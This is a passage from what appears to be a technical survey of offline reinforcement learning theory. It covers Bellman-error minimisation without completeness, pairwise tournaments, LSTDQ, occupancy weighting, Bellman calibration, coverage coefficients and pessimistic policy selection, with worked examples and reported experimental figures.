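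$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\ln S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

transitions. The first construction also works for policy evaluation and for processes with only three steps. In an online setting, the same problem is easy, because the learner can try both actions and compare the returns.

Earlier lower bounds assumed weaker data coverage. Ruosong Wang and co-authors (2020) and Zanette (2021) studied linear Q-functions. Wang's group required only that the logged data cover every direction in feature space, which can leave out important states. In Zanette's decision processes, no data distribution satisfies concentrability, so poor coverage could still explain the failure. Both constructions use deterministic transitions, which remove the noise bias from the squared TD loss, so the problem would be solvable if concentrability held.

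Foster and colleagues left open whether whole trajectories would help. Trajectories would help in their first construction, because a run that starts with action 2 passes through a planted state and shows where that state leads.

### Tournaments between pairs of candidates

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, keep realizability as the only assumption about the candidates and ask more of the log. Their algorithm, the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), compares candidates in pairs and builds a new helper class for each comparison. For candidates $f$ and $f'$:

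1. Round the values of both functions to a grid with spacing $\epsilon_0$.
2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if $f$ has the same rounded value at both and $f'$ does too.
3. Build targets from $f$ and average them within each group. This is a least-squares regression onto functions that are constant on the groups.
4. Record the root-mean-square distance between $f$ and the result.

The score of $f$ is its largest distance over all opponents $f'$, and the algorithm selects the candidate with the lowest score. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the scores have a closed form, because computing them requires only group averages.

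Grouping lets the method work without completeness. Averaging targets within groups is the same as applying the exact Bellman operator of a modified process, in which all members of a group share their average reward and transition probabilities. That operator shrinks the largest gap between two functions by a factor of $\gamma$, so it has exactly one fixed point. If $Q^*$ is one of the two candidates, it is constant on the groups (apart from rounding) and is therefore that fixed point. Any other function then has a nonzero discrepancy. Comparisons between two wrong functions may give meaningless results, but they do no harm, because they don't involve $Q^*$ and every wrong function is also compared with $Q^*$.

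In the three-state process, with a class containing $Q = (0.45, 0, 1)$ and $f' = (0.9, 0.5, 1.5)$, the estimated Bellman error converged to zero for both functions and so could not distinguish them. The tournament puts each state in its own group, because the two functions' values differ from state to state. The squared distance for $f'$ then equals its true Bellman error, 0.1, and the squared distance for $Q$ is zero.

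Larger groups can hide part of the residual, so the score is in general a lower bound on the size of the residual, apart from rounding and sampling error. The guarantee is about the distance to $Q^*$. Write $T_\phi$ for the operator of the modified process. Since $T_\phi Q^* = Q^*$,

$$\|f - Q^*\| \le \|f - T_\phi f\| + \|T_\phi f - T_\phi Q^*\|.$$

The last term is at most $\gamma$ times the distance between $f$ and $Q^*$ one step later in the modified process. Repeating the argument bounds the total by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the discrepancy, provided that the log covers the states the modified process visits.

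This is why ordinary concentrability is not enough. In the construction of Foster and colleagues, the tournament merges all intermediate states into one group. The modified process then moves from the start to $Z$, which no policy reaches in the real process, and the log has no rows from $Z$ to expose the wrong reward. Xie and Jiang therefore require

$$\mu(a\mid s) \ge \frac{1}{C_A}, \qquad P(s'\mid s,a) \le C_S\,\mu(s'),$$

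and the same bound $C_S$ for the starting distribution. These conditions carry over to the modified process for any grouping. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) describes this as stronger than covering every candidate policy. With deterministic transitions, for instance, every state that can follow another needs a share of at least $1/C_S$ of the log, so there can be at most $C_S$ such states.

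The price in data is high. With $C = C_SC_A$, finding a policy within $\epsilon V$ of the best takes a number of transitions of order

$$\frac{C^2\ln(|F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8},$$

up to logarithmic factors. One factor of $1/\epsilon^2$ is the usual statistical rate, and the other comes from the number of groups, which can be as large as $(V/\epsilon_0)^2$. For $C = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the expression exceeds $10^{14}$. It is a worst-case bound, and two real candidates may produce far fewer groups. If no candidate equals $Q^*$, the bound on the policy's shortfall has an additional term of $(4+8\sqrt C)/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest gap between $Q^*$ and the nearest candidate.

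Comparing every pair is impractical for training a network but easy for choosing among twenty trained networks, which is the use Xie and Jiang propose.

### Least-squares temporal difference learning

For linear functions and a fixed policy, LSTDQ solves $\hat A\hat\theta = \hat b$, with the averages defined earlier. It needs realizability and an invertible matrix. Suppose that $Q^\pi = \phi^\top\theta^*$, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the TD error of $Q^\pi$ in row $i$. Substituting $\theta^*$ into the equation leaves only noise:

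$$\hat A\theta^* - \hat b = \frac1n\sum_i\phi_i\varepsilon_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta - \theta^* = -\hat A^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_i\phi_i\varepsilon_i.$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero given the state and action, because $Q^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman equation. The argument never asks whether the class contains $Tf$ for any other $f$. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, a standard inequality for sums of independent vectors gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

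$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\| \le \frac{V}{\sigma\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $\hat A$. The same number bounds the error of the fitted function at every state and action. In the three-state process with the single feature $(0.45, 0, 1)$, $\sigma$ is about 0.2. For 100,000 rows and 95 per cent confidence, the fitted values are within about 0.055 of the truth.

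Unlike completeness, this condition is visible in the data, since we can compute $\sigma$ from the log. But good coverage doesn't guarantee it. Consider the process used earlier to make fitted Q-evaluation diverge, with zero rewards and functions $(\theta, 3\theta, 3\theta)$. If the log has a share $p$ of its rows from $s$, then

$$A = p\,(1-2.7) + (1-p)\,9 = 9 - 10.7\,p.$$

At $p = 0.9$, the share used earlier, $A$ is $-0.63$ and LSTDQ finds the true parameter. At $p = 0.84$, $A$ is 0.012, so noise in the rewards would affect the estimate about 50 times as much as at $p = 0.9$. At $p \approx 0.841$, $A$ is zero and every $\theta$ solves the equation, even though the log covers all three states. A small $\sigma$ also magnifies the error that arises when the class only approximately contains $Q^\pi$.

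Under these assumptions, the Bellman error of LSTDQ's solution goes to zero as the offline dataset grows. The guarantee doesn't extend to other candidates, whose estimated Bellman errors may still be far below their true values.

### Weighted averages of the residual

Averages of the TD error, unlike averages of its square, have no noise bias. An unweighted average would be a poor test because positive and negative residuals can cancel, but an average with the right weights gives exactly the quantity needed for policy evaluation.

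Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of $\pi$ from the start, and $J_f(\pi)$ the return that $f$ predicts there. Let $d^\pi$ be the discounted occupancy of $\pi$, the share of discounted time that the policy spends at each state and action, and let $w^\pi = d^\pi/\mu$. Jiang and Xie give an identity that, in these terms, becomes

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w^\pi(s,a)\left(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\right)\right].$$

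It holds because, along a trajectory, the discounted differences $f(s_t,a_t) - \gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$ add up to $f(s_0,a_0)$.

We don't know $w^\pi$, but we can assume that it belongs to a class $W$ of weight functions and choose the candidate whose worst weighted average is smallest:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in F}\ \max_{w\in W}\ \left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(s_i,a_i)\left(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma f(s_i',\pi)\right)\right|.$$

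If the weights lie between 0 and $C$, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound keep every average within $CV\sqrt{2\ln(2|F||W|/\delta)/n}$ of its mean. For $Q^\pi$, all the means are zero. If $F$ contains $Q^\pi$ and $W$ contains $w^\pi$, then

$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \le \frac{2CV}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|F||W|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The error in the predicted return thus shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, like the size of the residual under completeness.

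In the three-state process, with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ included, the weights are about 1.67 at $s$ and 2.25 at $L$ and $R$. The residual of $f' = (0.9, 0.5, 1.5)$ is $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$, and its weighted average is $0.4 \times 2.25 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, which is exactly how much $f'$ overstates the value of $s$. For $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$, the residuals at $L$ and $R$ cancel and the average is zero. This function predicts the right return from $s$ even though its Bellman error is 0.1, so the method can certify a predicted return without showing that the function has zero Bellman error.

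Uehara, Huang and Jiang developed this approach for policy evaluation in 2020, and Xie and Jiang studied a version for the optimal Q-function that same year. Zanette and Wainwright (2022) generalised it to Bellman equations that need to hold only on average, weighted by each of a chosen set of test functions. LSTDQ also has this form, with the features as the test functions.

Without completeness, the difficulty moves from the value class $F$ to the auxiliary class $W$, which van der Laan and Kallus (2025) describe as a shift of the structural requirement in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*. If we want the test functions to bound the Bellman error itself, $W$ has to be rich enough to detect every candidate's residual. In the construction of Foster and colleagues, the policy that takes action 2 visits only planted states, so its weight function reveals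 the planted set, and $W$ must contain one function for every possible set.

### Fitted Q-evaluation with occupancy weights

Van der Laan and Kallus use occupancy weights in a different way, to stabilise fitted Q-evaluation. The targets stay the same, and each regression minimises a weighted loss:

$$f_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat w(s_i,a_i)\left(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma f_k(s_i',\pi)\right)^2.$$

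The weight $\hat w$ estimates $d_\beta/\mu$, where $d_\beta$ is the discounted occupancy of $\pi$ when it starts from the logged states. The discount factor $\beta$ may differ from $\gamma$.

A short argument shows why these weights help. For two functions with difference $h$, the Bellman images differ by $\gamma$ times the average of $h$ at the next state and action. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The next-step distribution also satisfies $\beta\, d_\beta P_\pi \le d_\beta$, because the occupancy already includes what happens one step later. Together,

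$$\|T^\pi f - T^\pi f'\|_{d_\beta}^2 \le \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta P_\pi}[h^2] \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\beta}\,\|f-f'\|_{d_\beta}^2.$$

If $F$ is closed and convex, projecting onto it can't increase the distance. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$, which is below 1 whenever $\beta > \gamma^2$. There is no such guarantee under the log's own distribution $\mu$.

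We can check this on the divergent example, where 90 per cent of the rows start at $s$ and $\theta$ grows by a factor of 1.35 per round. With $\beta = 0.9$, the occupancy is 0.09 at $s$ and 0.0455 at each of $L$ and $R$. The remaining time falls after the process has ended, where every function is zero. The weighted regression minimises

$$0.09\,(\theta-2.7\,\theta_k)^2 + 0.091\,(3\theta)^2,$$

which gives $\theta_{k+1} \approx 0.27\,\theta_k$. The iteration now converges quickly to the true value, zero, with the same data and the same one-parameter class.

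With exact weights and unlimited data, the distance from the limit to $Q^\pi$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta)$ times the distance from $Q^\pi$ to the nearest function in $F$. For $\gamma = \beta = 0.9$, this factor is about 19.5. In practice we must estimate the weights, and van der Laan and Kallus show that errors in them matter only where $F$ fails to represent the Bellman images. The contribution of these errors would vanish under completeness and is of higher order under realizability alone. For functions of smoothness 1 in two dimensions, it scales with the square of the relative weight error.

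The method thus replaces completeness with realizability of $Q^\pi$ and of the occupancy ratio, plus coverage of the target policy. It bounds the distance to $Q^\pi$ under the policy's occupancy rather than the Bellman error. The convexity condition rules out ordinary neural networks of fixed width.

Van der Laan and Kallus tested learned weights on a version of CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, with random transitions and a discount factor of 0.98. Over 50 logs of 25,000 transitions each, weighting reduced the mean absolute error of the policy's value by a modest 14 per cent, from 6.000 to 5.148, and the weighted method did better on 44 of the logs. The effect was much larger in small artificial processes with exact weights, where the unweighted method converged slowly or diverged.

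### Bellman calibration

A weaker goal is to make a value function right on average among states with the same prediction. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work with functions $v(s)$ of the state alone and call $v$ Bellman calibrated for a policy $\pi$ if

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r+\gamma v(s') \mid v(s)\,\right].$$

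Calibration conditions only on the number $v(s)$, not on the full state as the Bellman equation does. The calibration error is the root-mean-square violation of the calibration condition. It is never larger than the square root of the Bellman error, and it can be much smaller. In the three-state process, the function $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$ has Bellman error 0.1 but is perfectly calibrated, because $L$ and $R$ share the prediction 0.5 and their average reward is 0.5.

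To calibrate an existing predictor $\hat v$, we sort the states into fixed bins by their original predictions. In each round, we build Bellman targets from the current values, average them within each bin and give every state in the bin that average. The result is constant on each bin, so the small class of such functions is closed under the binned update, whatever the original value class was.

The logged actions come from another policy, so van der Laan and Kallus combine a fitted model of the target with an importance-weighted correction for a single action. The resulting bias is the product of the errors in the model and in the weights, so it vanishes if either is exact. With $B$ bins, the calibration error is of order $\sqrt{(B/n)\ln(n/B)}$, plus this bias and a term for stopping after finitely many rounds. The theorem requires neither completeness nor realizability.

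Good calibration alone says little about accuracy. Van der Laan and Kallus bound the distance from $\hat v$ to the true value function $v^\pi$ by

$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\left\{\text{calibration error} + \min_\theta\|\theta(\hat v)-v^\pi\|_\mu\right\},$$

where $C$ is a coverage coefficient for the process that results from merging states with equal predictions. The minimum, called the refinement error, measures how well the best function of the prediction could do. No recalibration can reduce it. For $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$, it is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, because no function of the prediction can separate $L$ from $R$.

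In an experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, recalibrating Q-functions reduced their calibration error but barely changed their estimated Bellman error. Van der Laan and Kallus trained the Q-functions by fitted Q-evaluation for eleven target policies, froze them and recalibrated only their outputs. On separate trajectories, the calibration error fell to 0.79 times its original value, or 0.77 by a less biased estimate. The estimated Bellman error was 1.002 times the original, and the error in the policies' predicted returns was 0.978 times the original.

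### Calibrating along a learned error

Two states with the same prediction may need opposite corrections. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) therefore groups states by their estimated prediction error. The method needs a small sample of transitions from the target policy in addition to the log, so it is not purely offline.

First, a regression on the small sample fits a function $\hat e$ that predicts the TD error, $r + \gamma\hat v(s') - \hat v(s)$, from the state. Next, the algorithm sorts the logged states into bins by $\hat e(s)$, uses Bellman targets to calculate the average correction for each bin, and adds it to $\hat v$. As in ordinary calibration, it repeats this step with updated targets. For $(0.45, 0.5, 0.5)$ and enough data, $\hat e$ is $0$ at $s$, $-0.5$ at $L$ and $0.5$ at $R$. The bins now separate $L$ from $R$, and the corrections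 produce the true function.

The refinement error becomes the part of the true prediction error, $e = v^\pi - \hat v$, that no function of $\hat e$ can explain. If complete returns are available, we can train $\hat e$ to predict $e$ directly, and the refinement error is then at most the error of that regression. With one-step TD errors, $\hat e$ estimates the Bellman residual (with its sign reversed), whereas $e$ also depends on residuals at later states. Morimura's bound then includes the term

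$$\frac{\gamma\,\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon\,\|\hat e\|_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $C$ measures coverage of the target policy and $\varepsilon$ is an inherent Bellman error for functions of $\hat e$. It is zero only if $\hat e$ at the current state determines the distribution of $\hat e$ at the next. A form of completeness thus returns, for a one-dimensional class, and more data need not reduce it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 90.

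The experiments compare root-mean-square errors measured against simulated returns. "Direct" means adding $\hat e$ to the prediction without bins. The figures for the customer simulator are multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

| Task | Uncorrected | Bellman calibration | Direct | Error-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer simulator, neural predictor | 0.833 | 0.718 | 0.741 | 0.608 |
| Synthetic process | 0.429 | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.364 |
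| HalfCheetah | 25.66 | 29.48 | 23.43 | 22.98 |
| Hopper | 4.95 | 5.02 | 4.60 | 4.58 |
| Walker2d | 7.20 | 7.44 | 6.79 | 6.69 |

Bellman calibration made the predictor worse on four of these five tasks, even with the same extra data. The starting predictors had a lot of room for improvement. In the customer simulator, the predictor estimated the value of the logging policy, and on the three robot tasks Morimura fitted it to returns from a much weaker policy than the target. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the advantage over the direct correction was small compared with its uncertainty. When Morimura trained $\hat e$ on returns instead of TD errors for the robot tasks, the error-guided method's error changed by less than 2 per cent, although those returns were cut off at the end of each recorded window.

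## From small Bellman error to accurate values and good policies

A function with small Bellman error on the logged states nearly satisfies the Bellman equation there. An analyst usually wants to know whether the function predicts a policy's return correctly, or whether its greedy policy is good. The answer depends on the error at the states that the policy would visit, which may be rare in the log.

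### The telescoping identity

The method of weighted averages relied on an identity for the gap between the return $J_f(\pi)$ that $f$ predicts and the true return $J(\pi)$. The derivation uses $d_t$, the distribution of the state and action at step $t$ under $\pi$. The discounted occupancy is then $d^\pi = (1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t d_t$.

For any bounded $f$, we can write the predicted return as a telescoping sum:

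$$J_f(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\mathbb{E}[f(s_t,a_t)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})]\right).$$

Every value after step 0 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value at the start remains. The true return is $\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[r_t]$. Subtracting it leaves the average residual at each step:

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{d_t}\left[f-T^\pi f\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[f-T^\pi f\right].$$

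In the three-state process, the occupancy is 0.1 at $s$ and 0.045 at each of $L$ and $R$. The residual of $f' = (0.9, 0.5, 1.5)$ is 0.5 at both $L$ and $R$, so the identity gives $0.09 \times 0.5/0.1 = 0.45$, the same overstatement of the start value as before. This equals $0.9 \times 0.5$, the excess of 0.5 discounted by one step.

Jiang and Xie contrast the identity with the classical bound that the largest error in the values is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest residual. To guarantee accurate values, that bound requires a small residual at every state and action, but regression on logged data controls only an average over the data distribution. The identity also involves an average residual, but over a different distribution from that of the logged data.

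### From visited states to logged states

Suppose that $\pi$ visits no state-action pair more than $C_\pi$ times as often as the log contains it, so that $C_\pi = \max_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$. The absolute value of an average is at most the root mean square, which gives

$$|J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[(f-T^\pi f)^2\right]} \le \frac{\sqrt{C_\pi\,\mathcal{E}(f)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

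Under realizability and completeness, the minimiser $\hat f$ of the estimated Bellman error satisfies $\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \le 28V^2\Lambda/n$, so

$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \le \frac{V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{28\,C_\pi\Lambda}{n}}.$$

The fast rate for the squared residual becomes an ordinary $1/\sqrt n$ rate for the return, and the constants are large. With $V = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Lambda = 32$ and $C_\pi = 10$, 100,000 rows of data give a bound of about 3, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 90 million rows.

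For long episodes, the bound is still far better than the one for importance sampling. In the earlier process with one state and two actions, a policy that always takes the same action has $C_\pi = 2$ for any horizon, while the factor for importance sampling is $2^{20}$ over 20 steps.

Some of the looseness comes from converting averages to squares. For $f'$ in the three-state process, $C_\pi$ is 0.225 and the Bellman error is 0.1, so the bound is 1.5, more than three times the actual error of 0.45. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) instead applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the weighted average, which replaces $C_\pi$ with $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(d^\pi/\mu)^2]$, a number that is never larger. In this example it is about 0.037, and the bound falls to 0.61.

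### Three measures of coverage

The density ratio $C_\pi$ ignores the candidate class. If the log contains no row from some state that $\pi$ visits, $C_\pi$ is infinite, even when every candidate's residual there follows from its residuals elsewhere. Jiang and Xie describe two replacements that consider only the residuals that can occur:

$$C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}} = \max_{f\in F}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[(f-T^\pi f)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(f-T^\pi f)^2\right]}, \qquad C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}} = \max_{f\in F}\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[f-T^\pi f\right]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(f-T^\pi f)^2\right]}.$$

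Either $C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}}$ or $C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}}$ can replace $C_\pi$ in the return bound, and $C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}} \le C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}} \le C_\pi$. The coefficient $C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}}$ averages the residuals before squaring, so residuals of opposite sign cancel, as they do in the telescoping identity.

For a complete linear class with features $\phi$, the residuals are also linear in $\phi$. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$, $\Sigma_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi\phi^\top]$ and $\bar\phi_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]$. Then

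$$C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}} \le \lambda_{\max}\left(\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_\pi\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\right), \qquad C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}} \le \bar\phi_\pi^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bar\phi_\pi,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. A bounded $C_\pi^{\mathrm{sq}}$ requires the log to cover every feature direction that the policy uses. For $C_\pi^{\mathrm{avg}}$, it is enough to cover the policy's average feature vector.

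Two small example logs illustrate the difference. In log A, half the rows have features $(1,0)$ and half have $(0,1)$. The policy always visits a state that never appears in the log and has features $(0.6, 0.8)$. In log B, 99% of the rows have features $(1,0)$, 0.5% have $(1,1)$, and 0.5% have $(1,-1)$. The policy spends half its time at $(1,1)$ and half at $(1,-1)$, so its average feature vector is $(1,0)$. The table gives the density ratio and the two linear bounds.

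| | Density ratio | Squared errors | Averaged residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log A | infinite | 2 | 2 |
| Log B | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Log B contains little information about the weight on the second feature, but an error in that weight changes the predictions at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ by equal and opposite amounts, so the average is unaffected. An analyst who needs accurate values at the individual states, and not only the right return, must rely on $C^{\mathrm{sq}}$ calculated for runs that start from those states.

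We can't compute any of these coefficients directly from the log, because $d^\pi$ depends on unknown transition probabilities. But we can compute the smallest eigenvalue $\sigma$ of $\Sigma$. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, both linear bounds are at most $1/\sigma$ for every policy. This bound is useful with 50 features but not with one feature per state-action pair, because then $\sigma$ is the smallest share of any pair in the log and $1/\sigma$ is at least the number of pairs.

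### Why choosing a policy is harder

Now let $f$ be a candidate for $Q^*$ and $\pi_f$ its greedy policy. By construction, $f$ predicts at least as high a return for $\pi_f$ as for any other policy $\pi$. The shortfall $J(\pi)-J(\pi_f)$ is therefore at most the amount by which $f$ understates the return of $\pi$, plus the amount by which it overstates the return of $\pi_f$. Xie and Jiang apply the telescoping identity to both amounts:

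$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_f) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\left[Tf-f\right] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}}\left[f-Tf\right]\right).$$

The bound depends on how well the log covers the states that $\pi$ and $\pi_f$ visit. Requiring coverage of $\pi$ is reasonable, since we cannot expect to match a good policy without data about it. But $\pi_f$ depends on the data, so to get a guarantee in advance, we have to assume that the log covers every policy the algorithm might return. The shortfall is then at most $2\sqrt{C\,\mathcal{E}(f)}/(1-\gamma)$, where $C$ is the largest coverage coefficient over these policies.

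The assumption that the data cover all policies well can be impossible to satisfy. In a binary tree of depth 20, a different policy leads to each of the roughly one million endpoints. In any log, some endpoint makes up less than a millionth of the rows at that depth, but the policy that leads there reaches it every time. In a low-rank MDP with rank $d$ and $|A|$ actions, however, some data distribution covers all policies with a coefficient of at most $|A|d$, although the actual log may not come from it.

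The problem appears even without states. Suppose one action has mean reward 0.5 and 10,000 logged trials, and another has mean 0 and a single trial, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The action with one trial has the higher average about 31 per cent of the time. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation. The choice of action and the error in its estimate depend on the same data, so the action with the highest average tends to be one whose value is overestimated. If we subtract two standard errors from each average before comparing, we choose the worse action less than 1 per cent of the time. Pessimistic methods use this idea, ranking options by a lower bound on their value.

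### Version-space pessimism

In principle, we could subtract the return bound from each policy's estimated return. This would require the coverage coefficient of every policy, which we don't know. Xie and colleagues avoid the coefficient by using the version space. For each policy $\pi$ in a class $\Pi$, they keep the functions whose estimated Bellman error under $T^\pi$ is below a threshold, and score the policy by the lowest return that any of them predicts:

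$$F_\pi = \{f\in F:\ \hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon_0\}, \qquad J^-(\pi) = \min_{f\in F_\pi}J_f(\pi), \qquad \hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J^-(\pi).$$

Suppose a start state has two actions. The safe action gives reward 0.5 and ends the process. The risky action gives no reward and leads to a state $u$, and the log has no rows that start from $u$. The class contains two functions, both of which assign 0.5 to the safe action. One assigns 0 to $u$, and the other assigns 1 to $u$ and therefore 0.9 to the risky action. Both have zero Bellman error on the log. Minimising the estimated error may select the optimistic function, whose greedy policy earns nothing if $u$ is worth 0. Version-space pessimism scores the safe policy at 0.5 and the risky one at 0, so it chooses the safe one. If $u$ is worth 1, this choice loses 0.4.

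Jiang and Xie state the guarantee as follows. Fix any comparison policy $\pi_c$ in $\Pi$ and make three assumptions:

- The log covers $\pi_c$, with coefficient $C_{\pi_c}$.
- The class $F$ is complete under $T^{\pi_c}$.
- The class contains $Q^\pi$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi) \le c\,\frac{V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_c}\ln(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

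for some constant $c$.

The proof compares four numbers. Because $Q^\pi$ is in the class and satisfies its own Bellman equation, its estimate stays below the threshold and it remains in $F_\pi$. Hence $J^-(\pi) \le J(\pi)$ for every policy. This direction doesn't require completeness, since helpers can only overfit slightly. It follows that

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J^-(\hat\pi) \ge J^-(\pi_c) = J_f(\pi_c),$$

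where $f$ is the most pessimistic function in $F_{\pi_c}$. Completeness under $T^{\pi_c}$ turns the small estimate for $f$ into a small true Bellman error. The telescoping identity and coverage of $\pi_c$ then show that $J_f(\pi_c)$ is close to $J(\pi_c)$. For all other policies, the lower bound only has to be valid. It doesn't have to be tight, so realizability is enough. Xie and colleagues' original theorem assumed completeness for the whole policy class.

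If a single policy in $\Pi$ collected the log, that policy's coverage coefficient is 1, so the learned policy is worse than it by at most a statistical error. This guarantee matters to a hospital that is considering changing its current treatment rules.

Xie and colleagues also treat comparison policies that the log covers only in part. Their bound splits the policy's visits into a well-covered portion, which contributes an error of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, and a remainder. The remainder adds little error if the highest and lowest functions in the version space have similar values there. The split is used only in the proof, so the guarantee holds for the best split. Several earlier methods, by contrast, required the user to set a threshold on density ratios in advance.

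Searching over all policies is infeasible in large problems. Xie and colleagues' practical algorithm, PSPI, alternates between finding a function with a low predicted return for the current policy and a low estimated Bellman error, and shifting the policy towards actions to which this function assigns high values. The analysis requires completeness for every policy the algorithm generates. For linear classes, the bound on suboptimality shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, more slowly than the $n^{-1/2}$ rate of the full search.

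### Subtracting a penalty at every state

Jin and colleagues place the pessimism at individual states and actions instead of at the start. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backwards from the last of $H$ steps. At each step it fits a linear regression to the targets and subtracts a penalty from the fitted value,

$$b(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

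where $\hat\Lambda$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the logged rows for that step, plus the identity matrix. It then takes the greedy action for the reduced values. If $\beta$ is large enough for the penalty to exceed the regression error everywhere, the shortfall against the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is at most twice the total penalty that $\pi^*$ collects along its path. The log need not cover any other policy. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in a linear MDP, apart from factors of the dimension and the horizon.

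This algorithm uses only a sequence of regressions, so it is much easier to run than a search over version spaces, but it requires stronger assumptions about the environment. It subtracts a penalty from each function before passing it backwards, and the result may lie outside the linear class, so ordinary completeness no longer guarantees that the next regression is well specified. The usual remedy is to assume that $T$ maps every function into the class, which Jiang and Xie show is equivalent to assuming a linear MDP.

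PEVI's penalties also can't cancel. In log B, $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ is 101 at both states the policy visits, so PEVI's bound is as loose as if the coverage coefficient were 101. The bound for version-space pessimism can use the averaged coefficient, which is 1. For linear classes with few actions, Xie and colleagues' guarantee also requires fewer samples than the original analysis of PEVI, by a factor of about the number of features.

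### Dependence on the horizon

The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. For residual minimisation, the bound on the policy's shortfall contains this factor once, from the telescoping identity. The bounds in classical analyses of fitted Q-iteration contain it twice. One factor comes from bounding the distance between the final function and $Q^*$, which accumulates errors from all rounds, and the other comes from converting that distance into a loss of return.

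Xie and Jiang compare the numbers of samples needed to find a policy within $\varepsilon V$ of the best in the class. Apart from coverage and logarithms, they are of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ \text{ for residual minimisation}, \qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}\ \text{ for fitted Q-iteration}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon factors are ten thousand and a hundred million. The quadratic dependence has been shown to be tight for approximate value iteration in general, so this gap is not just a weakness of the proofs. But fitted Q-iteration achieves the linear dependence if it converges, because its fixed point then solves the min-max problem.

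The analysis of the iterative method also needs stronger coverage. It requires the log to cover each step's distribution $d_t$ separately, whereas the telescoping identity requires coverage only of their discounted average. Xie and Jiang illustrate this with a long chain of states and a single action, where the log has exactly the distribution $d^\pi$, so $C_\pi = 1$. But at step $t$ a run is certain to be at the $t$-th state, which makes up only $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ of the log. The per-step coefficient is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma)$.

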